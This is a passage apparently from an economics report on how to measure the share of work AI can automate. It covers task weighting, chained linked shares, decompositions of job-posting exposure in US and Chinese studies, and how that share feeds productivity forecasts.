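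Cadillac tasks distort a basket weighted by working time very little. If a worker spends ten minutes a week having AI build apps, that task gets a weight of ten minutes. But if an estimate of machines' share of all work values output by the labor it would have taken before AI, each app counts as months of work, which distorts the estimate a great deal. An analyst can limit the distortion by valuing only the quantity that people produced before AI in this way and reporting the additional output separately.

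These shifts can also happen inside a single O\*NET task, where the task weights won't show them. METR gives the example of secretaries, who have one task statement covering invoices, reports, memos, letters and financial statements. Suppose AI lets secretaries draft memos five times as fast and they start writing many more of them, while the whole task still takes the same share of their week. Usage records will show a fivefold speed-up, but mostly for memos. An analyst who applies that speed-up to the 2020 basket will overstate how much AI could have helped with the documents secretaries wrote that year. She should score a fixed basket on examples from the base year rather than on current use.

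### How time weights respond to a speed-up

Cunningham's model shows how far a speed-up can move a task's weight at different elasticities of substitution. A worker divides her time between a task that AI speeds up by a factor β and everything else. If the task took a share s₀ of her time before and takes s₁ afterward, then

s₁ / (1 − s₁) = [s₀ / (1 − s₀)] × β^(ε − 1)

where ε is the elasticity. Suppose the task takes half her day and AI makes it five times as fast. The bracket equals 1, so the new ratio is simply 5^(ε − 1).

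| Elasticity | Ratio of time on the task to time on the rest | Task's share of the day | Output of the task, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 17% | 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 31% | 3.1 times |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 5 times |
| 2 | 5 | 83% | 8.3 times |

If AI can do only this task, the automatable share of her current work goes from 50% to anywhere between 17% and 83%, even though AI's abilities are the same in every row.

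An analyst who has no new survey could adjust the old weights by assuming that people still do every task in the same proportions, which is the top row of the table. Or she could leave the weights alone by assuming that people still spend the same share of time on each task, which is the row for an elasticity of 1. Statistical offices face the same choice when they introduce spending weights that are already two or three years old. According to the IMF's *Updating CPI Weights and Linking New to Previous CPI Series*, studies in Denmark, the United States and New Zealand found that keeping the spending shares fixed came closer to the Törnqvist index than keeping the quantities fixed. This is only weak evidence for leaving old time shares alone, because people may adjust their work quite differently from their shopping.

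With two surveys, she can estimate the elasticity instead of assuming it. If the task's share of time rises from 50% to 60% after a fivefold speed-up, the ratio of time on the task to time on everything else rises from 1 to 1.5, and the elasticity is 1 + ln 1.5 / ln 5, or about 1.25. The IMF describes a similar calculation for household spending, and its worked example with 90 food items gives 0.99. But it also cites Greenlees, who found that US elasticities varied greatly from year to year, so an estimate from one period may not hold in the next. The elasticity affects more than the weights. Anthropic's estimates of AI's effect on national productivity roughly triple when it rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

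The formula can't predict new tasks. If nobody spent time on a task before, s₀ is zero, and s₁ stays at zero however large the speed-up. To add such a task to the basket, researchers have to observe the work again.

Time shares are also getting harder to observe. In a February 2026 progress report, METR noted that many developers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure of time per task. In METR's later survey, the most common fault was that answers about working time added up to an impossible total. Researchers could reduce such errors by asking people to divide the hours of their own attention on a single recent day among their tasks, and by having the questionnaire check the total.

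### Joining short periods into a linked share

The inequality between the three kinds of uplift applies to productivity, not to automatable shares. If the assumptions hold, uplift on new tasks is never below uplift on old tasks, but the share of new work that AI can do may be above or below the share of old work, as the table of elasticities shows. The gain in value also lies between uplift on old tasks and uplift on new tasks, whereas no such quantity lies between the fixed-basket and current-basket shares. At the end of the earlier example with tasks A to D, the fixed-basket share was 100% and the current-basket share was 0%. A simple average would be 50% and a Fisher average 0%, and neither would describe any work that people did.

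Chaining is more useful than averaging. To build a linked share, an analyst takes the basket at the start of each period and scores it for the AI available at the start and at the end. She then calculates how much of the work that AI couldn't do at the start it still can't do at the end:

r = (1 − share with new AI) / (1 − share with old AI)

The linked share is 1 minus the product of these fractions over all the periods.

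In the example, the first advance made 60% of human work automatable and left 40%. The second made half of the new mix of B and C automatable. That leaves 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, so the linked share is 80%.

This construction is an illustration, not an established statistic, and the 20% doesn't refer to any particular tasks. The 80% combines two advances, each measured against the work people were doing when it arrived. If AI advanced ten times, each time becoming able to do half of the work people were then doing, and people always found new work, the linked share would reach 99.9% even though everyone was still fully employed.

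The result also depends on how far people have moved before the second advance. The next table keeps both advances the same and varies only this.

| Hours when machines become able to do B | Calculation of what remains | Linked share |
|---|---|---|
| B 50, C 50 (everyone has moved) | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 80% |
| A 30, B 45, C 25 (people are halfway) | 0.4 × (0.25 / 0.70) = 0.14 | 86% |
| A 60, B 40 (nobody has moved) | 0.4 × 0 = 0 | 100% |

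Machines end up with the same abilities in all three rows. The linked share is lower when people move quickly because they already spend part of their time on C, which the second advance doesn't automate. The order of the advances also matters. Suppose machines learn B first, people move to 50 hours of A and 50 of C, and machines then learn A. The remaining share is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, so the linked share is 70%.

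A country where employers adopt AI quickly could therefore report a lower linked share than one where they adopt it slowly, even if both have the same AI, so a linked share doesn't measure AI progress alone. It is better suited to tracking how much of people's work AI has become able to do over a period so long that the original basket no longer resembles anyone's job.

Linked shares don't add up across occupations either. Take two occupations with equal hours. In one, AI becomes able to do half the work each year for two years, and people replace that work with new tasks. In the other, AI can do nothing. Their linked shares are 75% and 0%, which average 37.5%. But for both occupations together, a quarter of the work becomes automatable each year, so the linked share is 1 − 0.75², or 44%. Whelan describes the same problem in chained US output, where economists had reached badly wrong conclusions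 by subtracting the computer industry from the total. To get a group's linked share, an analyst has to link the group's own baskets.

Errors can also build up in a chained index. Price statisticians test for this by adding a copy of the first period to the end of the series and checking whether the index returns to its starting point. Diewert reports that indices built from shops' scanner data often fail the test badly, a problem he calls chain drift. Shoppers stock up during a sale and buy less than usual afterward, so the index falls with the sale price but doesn't fully recover.

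A linked share can drift in the same way. Suppose people divide their time equally between two tasks, and raters decide that AI can do the first, which leaves 50% of the work. People then cut that task to 20% of their time, and the raters discover that AI can't do it after all. In the current basket, the correction raises the remaining work from 80% to 100%, so the linked remainder is multiplied by 1 / 0.8 and rises from 50% to 62.5%. The linked share is then 37.5%, although AI can do neither task. A fixed-basket share would have returned to zero. Analysts who correct a score should therefore recalculate every earlier link that used it.

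### Rules for each revision

Every revision needs an overlap period for which the analyst has both the old and new baskets. The IMF advises statistical offices that rarely change their weights to collect prices for both baskets for a whole year, because some goods are missing or unusually expensive in any single month. Work is seasonal too, so surveying an accountant only in tax season would overstate the share of their time spent on tax returns. During the overlap, the same raters should score the old and new AI on both baskets, which is easiest with open-weight raters like those of Mouchel and colleagues.

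New items are a problem for price statisticians because the items have no earlier price. In theory, the missing price should be the reservation price, which is just high enough to stop anyone from buying the item. In practice, statistical offices often use the price trend of something similar. In the IMF's example, a country adds brisket and corned beef to its basket. It uses the past price trend of stewing beef for brisket, and the average trend for all meat for corned beef, which has no closely similar item.

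Borrowing scores for new tasks in this way would be a mistake. When C entered the example, the old basket's average would have given it a score of 0.6, since machines could then do 60% of that basket. Its true score was zero, which was why people had moved to it. An analyst who has kept an old AI model doesn't need to borrow a score, because they can still try the model on the new task. The price office had no such option with brisket, since it couldn't go back and collect a price it had missed.

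She also needs a rule for what counts as new. It would be reasonable to add a task when a set proportion of workers in an occupation, say 5%, report doing it and no existing statement covers it. If a new statement only rewords an old one, the task should keep its identifier and history. If employers have split a task or merged several, she should record which old tasks correspond to which new ones, as Wright's agents did for hand and machine production in the 1890s.

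How to treat a vanished task in a link depends on why it disappeared.

| What happened to the task | Earlier example | Treatment in the link |
|---|---|---|
| A machine does it | Reading the amounts on checks | Count it as automated |
| A machine made it unnecessary | Keypunching | Count it as automated, but report its weight separately |
| Other workers do it | Carving lasts for shoes | Move its weight to their occupation |
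| Customers do it unpaid | Dialing telephone calls | Remove it from paid work without counting it as automated |

Diewert advises against simply carrying forward the last known price of a missing product. An analyst who uses an out-of-date O\*NET description carries forward a task's old weight in the same way, and so should revise the published links once a new survey shows that the task has ended.

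The IMF recommends updating spending weights at least every five years, and its updated manual places more emphasis on the benefits of doing so more often. But it also warns that chaining more than once a year tends to cause drift, sometimes within a single year. It therefore seems sensible to update and chain the task basket for an automatable share at most once a year, even in the most exposed occupations.

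Annual links also reduce a discrepancy that can go unnoticed when periods are long. The linked share of 80% uses the basket at the start of each period. If the analyst had used the basket at the end, after people had moved, machines could have done none of it, and the linked share would have been 0%. The two agree if each advance and each move falls in a separate period. For example, if machines learned A in one year, people moved in the next, and machines learned B in the year after, the links would be 60%, 0% and 50% with either set of baskets, and the linked share would be 80%.

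Real workplaces won't separate so neatly, so the analyst should publish the linked share calculated twice, once from starting baskets and once from ending baskets. A wide gap between the two means people's mix of work changed a lot within single periods, and the result depends heavily on when she ran her surveys. She should also publish the fixed-basket and current-basket shares and every task's weight and scores, so that others can recalculate the links with different rules. If she reports productivity, she should give uplift separately for old and new tasks and say which basket each figure uses.

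## Separating the causes of a change in the share

If an analyst updates her basket and finds that the current-basket share has fallen, the cause could be reallocation between kinds of job or redesign within them. Either can happen while better AI pushes the share up. She needs to know the cause to maintain the basket properly, because reweighting the occupations captures only reallocation. Two large studies of job postings, one American and one Chinese, disagree about how much redesign there has been.

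### The Kitagawa decomposition

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for explaining why two populations have different death rates. One population's rate may be higher because it has more old people, or because people of the same age are more likely to die in it. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) describes a two-part version of her method and a three-part version that also includes the interaction between the two causes. The method works for exposure if kinds of job replace age groups.

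Let wⱼ be the share of postings that are for job j, Eⱼ the job's average exposure, and Δ the change between two dates. The change in average exposure is then the sum of three terms:

- Reallocation = Σ Δwⱼ × Eⱼ at the start
- Redesign = Σ wⱼ at the start × ΔEⱼ
- Interaction = Σ Δwⱼ × ΔEⱼ

Suppose there are only two kinds of job.

| | Share of postings, start | Share of postings, end | Exposure, start | Exposure, end |
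|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical jobs | 50% | 40% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Care jobs | 50% | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Average exposure falls from 0.50 to 0.40. The three terms are:

- Reallocation = −0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = −0.06
- Redesign = 0.5 × −0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = −0.05
- Interaction = −0.1 × −0.1 + 0.1 × 0 = +0.01

The interaction is positive here because the redesign term uses clerical jobs' old share of postings, 50%. Their share is now only 40%, so the drop in their exposure lowers the average by less than the redesign term indicates.

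Analysts who want only two terms have to assign the interaction to one or both of them. Kitagawa's two-part version divides it equally, which gives −0.055 for reallocation and −0.045 for redesign. The formula that Atalay and colleagues used for newspaper advertisements adds all of it to reallocation, which gives −0.05 for each term. Reallocation accounts for 55% of the fall under Kitagawa's version and 50% under Atalay and colleagues' formula.

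The choice can matter more in real data. In *Within-Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do*, Freeman, Ganguli and Handel (2020) split changes in American jobs between 2005 and 2015 into change within occupations, change between occupations and an interaction. For workers' ratings of how automated their jobs were, these terms were −0.027, −0.024 and +0.011. The first two look about equal, but if the interaction is added to the change between occupations, the change within occupations is about twice as large as the change between them, so it is safer to publish all three terms.

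### Adding a term for AI progress

The three terms explain the whole change only if AI is the same at both dates. To account for progress in AI, the analyst has the same raters score the original tasks for both the old AI and the new one. Suppose the scores in the example are all for the new AI, and the old AI would have scored 0.6 on the original clerical jobs and 0.1 on care jobs.

| Work scored | AI system | Average exposure |
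|---|---|---|
| Original jobs | Old | 0.35 |
| Original jobs | New | 0.50 |
| Current jobs | New | 0.40 |

AI progress raises the share by 0.15, and changes in the work lower it by 0.10. The published share therefore rises from 0.35 to 0.40, and a reader who saw only those two figures would underestimate both effects.

The progress term is the change in the fixed-basket share. An analyst could also measure progress on the current jobs, which might give a slightly different answer. For example, if the old AI would have scored 0.5 on the redesigned clerical jobs, it would have averaged 0.26 across the current jobs, and progress would be 0.14.

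Changing raters between the two dates could easily change the measured share more than any of these terms. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) had nine language models rate the same tasks in the same British occupations. The share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. Ratings differed about as much between generations of one company's models as between models from different companies, so upgrading to the latest version also counts as changing raters.

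### The American study

Wang and colleagues measured exposure for each US job posting in their sample. They began with 188 million postings from the data company Lightcast and sampled 5% of those in each combination of occupation, industry and seniority. One language model extracted three to ten tasks from each posting. A second applied the halved-time test to every task and gave half credit to tasks that would need further software. Wang and colleagues then treated the 25,349 combinations, which they call cells, as the kinds of job in the decomposition, and compared each quarter with the 2021 average.

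By the second quarter of 2025, average exposure was 0.020 below its 2021 level of about 0.40. Of the change from the third quarter of 2023 onward, Wang and colleagues attribute 52% to reallocation, 39.5% to redesign and 8.5% to interaction.

Wang and colleagues calculate these percentages by adding up the absolute values of each term over eight quarters and dividing by the total for all three, so the percentages are not shares of the net fall. In the clerical example, the same calculation gives 50% for reallocation, 42% for redesign and 8% for interaction, even though the interaction made the fall smaller.

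| Postings | Reallocation | Redesign | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 39.5% | 8.5% |
| Junior | 60% | 18% | 22% |
| Intermediate | 48% | 45% | 7% |
| Senior | 71% | 24% | 5% |

"Intermediate" includes every posting without clear wording about seniority. That is 87% of the sample, so the figures for all postings are close to the intermediate ones. Among senior postings, reallocation began to reduce exposure in the second quarter of 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT. The interaction is largest among junior postings, where employers advertised more of the jobs whose exposure was falling and fewer of those whose exposure was rising. Both changes reduced average exposure.

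As a check, Wang and colleagues used a regression to compare postings before and after ChatGPT. Changes in observable characteristics, such as occupation, industry and remote work, account for about two-thirds of the fall, and occupation accounts for about 90% of that part. The regression therefore attributes about 60% of the fall to the mix of jobs, more than the earlier 52%, though the two methods don't measure exactly the same thing. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that this kind of regression and Kitagawa's method are identical only under narrow conditions.

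### The Chinese study

In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 752.6 million advertisements posted on five Chinese recruitment platforms between January 2022 and June 2026. This is a different team from the one that compared O\*NET releases. They used language models to build a catalog of 44,479 tasks from employers' wording, then searched every advertisement for those tasks. Each task has a single score between 0 and 1 for how far current language models could speed it up or take it over.

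For their main comparison, Chen and colleagues measured how each occupation's share of postings on the two largest platforms changed from the last quarter of 2023 to the first four months of 2026. They plotted the change in the logarithm of that share against the occupation's exposure and found a slope of −1.33. If one occupation's exposure was 0.1 higher than another's, its share of postings typically fell by about 12% relative to the other's. For 697 broad categories of task, the slope was −0.83, or about 8% for the same difference in exposure. Both correlations are weak, at −0.25 and −0.23, so many occupations and task categories did not follow the pattern.

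Tasks can decline more slowly than occupations because most tasks appear in more than one occupation. Suppose half of all mentions of report writing are in job postings for one occupation and half are in postings for another. If postings for the first occupation fall by half and postings for the second stay the same, mentions of report writing fall by only a quarter.

Chen and colleagues also split the change in each task category's share into a part from the mix of occupations and a part from the mix of tasks within occupations. The slope was −0.74 for the occupation part and −0.01 for the task part. Exposed tasks became less common because employers posted fewer advertisements for the occupations that include them. Employers did not systematically drop exposed tasks from the remaining advertisements.

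The result for average exposure is slightly different. On the three platforms with the most consistent coverage, it fell by 0.012 over roughly the same period. With the occupation weights fixed at their 2023 values, it would have risen by 0.012, so the mix of occupations lowered it by 0.024 and changes within occupations offset half of that. The difference may be partly because this average includes requirements for candidates, such as skills and certificates, as well as tasks.

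### Whether the studies hold AI constant

Both studies hold AI's abilities fixed. Wang and colleagues used the same model and instructions to rate advertisements from every year, so they judged a 2021 advertisement by what AI could do at the time of the study. Chen and colleagues scored each task once and applied that score to all years. The falls in exposure therefore show that the work, or at least employers' descriptions of it, moved away from what recent AI can do. They don't show that AI could do less of the advertised work in 2025 than in 2021.

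A weakness of the American method is that the model rates every posting afresh, so it might label the same task differently in 2021 and 2025 postings if the wording differs. Random errors should cancel out over millions of postings, but errors caused by a general change in how employers write would not. In the Chinese study, a task keeps its score however employers word it, as long as the search still recognizes it.

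### Why the answers differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how the two teams present their results. Applying the American formula to the change in Chinese average exposure, with the interaction counted as reallocation, gives 67% reallocation and 33% redesign. That seems fairly close to the American figures, but redesign raised exposure in China and lowered it in the United States. This difference in direction is the more important disagreement, and it doesn't show in percentages without plus and minus signs.

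The studies also cover different periods. By the last quarter of 2023, when the Chinese comparison begins, American exposure had already fallen 0.018 from its 2021 level, about 90% of its net fall. The difference in timing can't fully explain the disagreement, because Wang and colleagues find that redesign continued to reduce exposure by growing amounts after 2023. Recalculating the American results with late 2023 as the baseline would show how much of the disagreement remains.

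Group size doesn't seem to explain the difference between the two studies. Broad groups tend to inflate estimates of redesign, and the Chinese study uses fewer, broader groups (962 occupations in the main comparison), so it should have found more redesign than the American one. When Chen and colleagues instead fixed the weights of 22,338 occupation-industry combinations, they got almost the same answer as with occupations alone. The American cells are much smaller, averaging about 20 sampled postings per quarter, so the results for any single cell are unreliable, although the errors should mostly cancel in the total.

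Differences between countries are harder to rule out. In Britain, Henseke and colleagues compared surveys of workers from 2017 and 2023–24. Average exposure rose by 4.5 percentile points, and 99.6% of the increase came from people moving into more exposed occupations. Freeman and colleagues followed 170 characteristics of American jobs using O\*NET's questionnaires for workers and found that most of the change occurred within occupations. American employers may redesign jobs more readily, but each of these studies measured tasks differently.

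The British survey, for instance, covers only 44 broad activities, so a programmer who used to write code and now checks code written by AI might give the same answers in both years.

The most likely explanation seems to be that the two posting studies describe tasks differently. If an employer changes "write monthly reports" to "check monthly reports drafted by AI", the American method extracts a new task and rates it separately, so the posting's exposure can fall. The Chinese method records a change only if the new wording matches a different task in its catalog, so it misses the redesign if both phrases match the same report-writing task. The catalog is detailed enough to detect many changes, but the calculation that gave a slope of −0.01 groups the catalog's tasks into 697 categories, so it also misses shifts between tasks in the same category.

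The American method could have the opposite fault and count new wording as new work. Researchers could check by applying both methods to the same postings. If they matched the American postings to a fixed catalog and no longer found a redesign, they could read a sample of the postings for which the two methods gave different results and judge whether the work had changed.

### Why neither study shows that AI caused the change

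Employers in exposed industries may have cut hiring for reasons unrelated to AI. Interest rates rose sharply in the United States in 2022, and finance, information and professional services are both sensitive to rates and highly exposed to AI. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated their decomposition within each industry, so that a general hiring cut in finance could not affect the result. The redesign component stayed about the same and the reallocation component became somewhat smaller. But a bank facing higher interest rates may cut its analysts more than its security guards, and that would still appear as reallocation away from exposed jobs.

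In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used American unemployment insurance records and found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Exposure appeared to have a large effect after ChatGPT's release when they left interest rates out of their model, but the effect was no longer significant once they allowed interest rates to affect exposed occupations differently. According to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026), the underlying problem is that exposure indices give high scores to office and clerical work, where hiring also responds differently to the business cycle.

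The Chinese results have the same weakness. Average exposure still falls when Chen and colleagues leave out real estate, construction, and information and software, three industries that had their own downturns. But sales jobs were among those that declined most, as one would expect in an ordinary slump in demand, so Chen and colleagues describe their findings as consistent with either explanation.

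Remote work is another possible cause. People can often do exposed jobs from home, and employers hired for many of these jobs during the pandemic. Henseke and colleagues found that British advertisements for exposed occupations fell relative to others after ChatGPT's release, continuing an earlier decline. The fall disappeared once they allowed for changes in demand for jobs that people can do from home. With seven of the nine sets of ratings, advertisements for exposed occupations then rose relative to others. Exposure and suitability for remote work are so closely correlated (0.82) that their effects are difficult to separate.

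Changes in which employers advertise online can also look like changes in work. The Chinese data contain 30 million postings from 2022 and 287 million from 2025, partly because the data's coverage of the platforms expanded. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing shares within each platform, and exposure falls within each of the three platforms they examine separately. But if factories and delivery companies began using a platform that had mainly served offices, its average exposure would fall even if no employer had changed its hiring. The decomposition would attribute that fall to reallocation, which accounts for nearly all of the change in the Chinese study.

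Something similar may have affected the American data. Average exposure dropped by 0.016 between the second and third quarters of 2023, about four-fifths of the total fall since 2021. Wang and colleagues note that AI tools for companies, such as ChatGPT Enterprise, were becoming available then, though they don't claim these caused the drop. OpenAI released ChatGPT Enterprise only at the end of August 2023, so employers would have had about a month to change their postings. A drop this sudden could also come from a change in the websites Lightcast covers or in how it classifies postings, and an analyst should check for this before looking for an economic cause.

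Recruiters' use of AI to write job advertisements also complicates the estimates, especially those of redesign. A chatbot may add standard phrases about coordinating with colleagues and reporting progress. Because the American method extracts at most ten tasks from a posting, these phrases could displace more specific duties and change the posting's exposure. In the Chinese data, the fastest-growing combinations of tasks typically join technical work to coordination, documentation or compliance. Chen and colleagues warn that this may be formulaic language rather than a real change in jobs. Comparing employers who use AI to write their advertisements with similar employers who don't would help show how large the effect is.

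Even a perfectly accurate record of postings would exaggerate some changes in work and miss others. Suppose an economy has 1,000 clerks with an exposure of 0.8 and 1,000 carers with an exposure of 0.2. A fifth of each group leaves every year, so employers normally advertise 200 jobs of each kind. One year they replace all the carers who leave but only half of the clerks.

| | Clerks' share | Average exposure |
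|---|---|---|
| Postings in a normal year | 50% | 0.50 |
| Postings this year | 33% | 0.40 |
| People employed at the end of this year | 47% | 0.48 |

Average exposure falls by 0.10 in job postings but by only about 0.02 among workers. If employers keep replacing only half of the clerks who leave, average exposure among workers will gradually keep falling. If they go back to replacing all of them the next year, average exposure in postings will return almost to its earlier level.

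Postings don't correspond exactly to vacancies, since an employer may advertise one job several times or never fill it. This does not seem to explain the Chinese result, because the slope for occupations steepens to −1.76 when Chen and colleagues count each distinct description only once.

Job postings can miss redesign, because employers can change their current employees' tasks without advertising anything. If the remaining 900 clerks hand half of their typing to AI and spend the time on customers, the change won't appear in any posting until one of them leaves and the employer advertises for a replacement. A decomposition based on postings could therefore find no redesign in an occupation where most people's work has changed. To detect redesign, an analyst has to survey the same occupations at two dates, with questions detailed enough to distinguish writing a report from checking one.

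## Testing the share against output and employment

Governments and companies want to know how much work AI can do mainly to forecast output and jobs. Economists use the automatable share to forecast output with a simple formula, and to forecast jobs by assuming that more exposed occupations will shrink relative to others. The formula's results differ by a factor of ten, depending on the inputs. Forecasts of jobs at risk go back further, but few have been properly tested.

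### From a share to an output forecast

Suppose a firm spends $100, of which $20 goes on processing invoices, and software cuts that $20 by 10%. The firm saves $2, or 2% of its costs. Hulten's theorem applies the same arithmetic to a whole economy. When a task becomes slightly cheaper, productivity rises by the task's share of total cost times the proportional saving. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) used a version of the theorem to estimate AI's effect on productivity from the fraction of tasks affected and the average saving on each.

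The economists Aghion and Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and got a result ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* gives the inputs, which the formula multiplies together.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks' share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Part of this that is profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
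| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labor's share of value added, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

Together, the disagreements multiply to a tenfold difference, though none is larger than threefold. The largest is over the exposed share, so any error in scoring tasks changes the forecast by the same proportion. Giving full instead of half credit for software that nobody had built raised the exposed share in the 2023 ratings from 31% to 47%, which would raise the output forecast by half in this formula. Yin and colleagues found a 3.6-fold difference between language models rating the same tasks, which is larger than the gap between Acemoglu's exposed share and Aghion and Bunel's.

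The theorem also requires cost weights from the starting period. Using Bouquet and Sheffi's share of working time (57%) instead of their share of pay (66%) would make the forecast about 14% too low.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents three scenarios for 2030 instead of one forecast. The productivity figures below come from the MIT Stone Center comparison, and the rest from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

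| Scenario | Share of tasks done with AI | Productivity gain | GDP gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Substantial | 12% | 3.1% | 8.3% |
| Extreme | nearly a third | 13.4% | 32% |

Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario has about eight times the share of tasks of their modest one but 19 times the productivity gain, because they also assume a larger saving on each task. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the share and still disagree widely about output. This seems to happen in practice. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will progress.

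### Tamkin and McCrory's estimate

In 2025 Tamkin and McCrory of Anthropic used records of AI use to estimate how much time it saves. They had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task took with AI and how long a professional would have needed without it. By Claude's estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut the time by 80%. They matched the conversations to O\*NET tasks and weighted each task by its share of the occupation's time, which Claude also estimated, and by the occupation's share of all US pay.

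METR summarizes the calculation in one line. People regularly use Claude for about 11% of tasks, weighted by pay, and a task that takes 80% less time is five times as fast, so the gain is

0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.177

or about 17% more output. Tamkin and McCrory spread this over ten years, which gives 1.8% a year, as much as US labor productivity has grown annually since 2019. They describe it as an exercise and not a prediction, because it assumes that every employer adopts AI within the decade and that AI doesn't improve.

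The 80% time saving is doubtful because Claude can't see the time people spend checking and correcting its work after the conversation ends. Tamkin and McCrory tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with recorded times. The rank correlation between estimated and recorded times was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, so Claude can tell long tasks from short ones about as well as developers can. But this test covered only the time a task takes without AI. Controlled trials, many of them with older models, have found savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in some cases a loss of time. With a saving of 26%, the formula gives about 3% more output instead of 17%.

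METR's main objection is that, within a single O\*NET task, people shift toward whatever AI speeds up most, like the secretaries who write more memos. If the fivefold speed-up applied to only a third of the work that people used to do within the 11%, the formula would give 6%. METR points out that, with enough shifting, even an enormous speed-up on the observed tasks could bring only a tiny gain in value.

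Evidence from METR's own studies supports the objection. Some developers in METR's trial of AI coding tools (2026) reported that once they had AI agents, they chose different kinds of tasks to make use of AI's strengths. METR's analysis of coding transcripts (2026) estimated that seven of its technical staff worked 1.5 to 13 times as fast on the tasks they did with an AI agent. Its author regards these figures as a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower.

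Tamkin and McCrory's estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out valuable new work and tasks missing from the sample, and because AI has improved since 2025. METR still thinks the estimate is more likely to be too high.

### Why the formula fails for large savings

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. To apply it to a fivefold speed-up, Tamkin and McCrory in effect add up many small savings and weight each one by the task's original share of cost. Cunningham and Whitfill explain that this amounts to assuming an elasticity of substitution of one, meaning that people do 1% more of a task whenever it becomes 1% cheaper, so its share of cost never changes.

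With other elasticities, if AI makes a share s of all work β times as fast and people use the freed time wherever it is worth most, output is multiplied by

[1 − s + s × β^(ε − 1)]^(1/(ε − 1))

where ε is the elasticity. At an elasticity of exactly one, this becomes β^s. The table shows how much output rises when s is 11%.

| Elasticity | 5 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
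| 0 | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 23% | 26% |
| 1 | 19% | 66% | no limit |

(The 19% is Tamkin and McCrory's result. Their 0.177 is a logarithm, and e^0.177 is 1.19.)

When the elasticity is below one, automated tasks make up a smaller share of cost as they get cheaper, so each further improvement matters less. At 0.5, a fivefold speed-up cuts their share from 11% to about 5%. An economist looking back can apply the logarithmic formula to the average of the two shares and get a gain of 14%, close to the correct 13%. A forecaster can't take that average, because they know only the starting share.

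The slow tasks then limit output. Anthropic gives the example of a home inspector who can write reports faster with AI but still has to travel to each house. Even if the reports took no time, she could inspect only as many houses as she could reach.

### Jones and Tonetti's history of automation

Jones and Tonetti (2026) call these slow tasks "weak links" in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* and build a model of economic growth around them. To fit the growth model to American history, they had a language model list the essential tasks in each sector and judge which ones machines did in each decade.

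In the private business sector, machines did about a third of the tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, according to the January version of Jones and Tonetti's paper. Yet the share of income that went to capital, meaning the owners of machines, buildings and software, rose only from 35% to 42%. Similarly, a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of business income that goes to computers has fallen from around 4.3% in 2000 to 3.0%. The share of tasks that are automated is therefore a poor guide to the share of income that goes to machines.

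The model splits annual productivity growth into two parts:

growth = general improvement + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

General improvement includes people getting better at their tasks. For American business since 1950, the March version estimates productivity growth as −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2% a year. Nearly all of this growth comes from machines improving faster than people, but it depends on machines continually taking over more tasks. If machines had improved just as quickly but done only the tasks they did in 1950, those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the economy would have lost 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023.

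They also show that the handover from person to machine itself adds nothing to productivity if machines improve smoothly. Firms switch when the machine and the person cost the same, so the gain comes later, as the machine continues to improve. An automatable share could therefore rise by ten points in a year without any increase in that year's output, even if every employer adopted AI immediately. An analyst testing a share against output has to allow several years for the gain to appear.

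The historical estimate is uncertain. It falls from 87% to 57% if the elasticity is 0.1 instead of 0.3. If tasks were automated only half as fast as the language model judged, machines would have improved just 0.1 points a year faster than people, leaving little basis for the result. The task list is also fixed. Jones and Tonetti asked for tasks that people did in 1950 and that production still requires, and they model new work as a new way of doing an old task, much as Davidson does. Machines can therefore do 81% of the tasks while most adults still have jobs.

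Jones and Tonetti also calculate the effect of infinitely productive AI on cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP. If s is the share of GDP that AI automates, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(ε / (1 − ε))

With an elasticity of 0.5, GDP rises by 50%. The March version uses an elasticity of 0.3, which gives a rise of 19% under the same formula. For software, which is about 2% of GDP, the gain at 0.5 is only 2%.

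These figures assume that nothing else changes, so the people who did the automated work don't take up other tasks. If they moved to the remaining two-thirds of the economy and were as productive as the people and equipment already there, the output of those tasks would also rise by half. At an elasticity of 0.5, the total gain would then be 125% (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25) instead of 50%. Many office workers could not become electricians or nurses quickly, so the gain would probably be lower at first and grow as people retrained. A forecast of output therefore needs an estimate of how people will move between tasks, which the automatable share doesn't supply.

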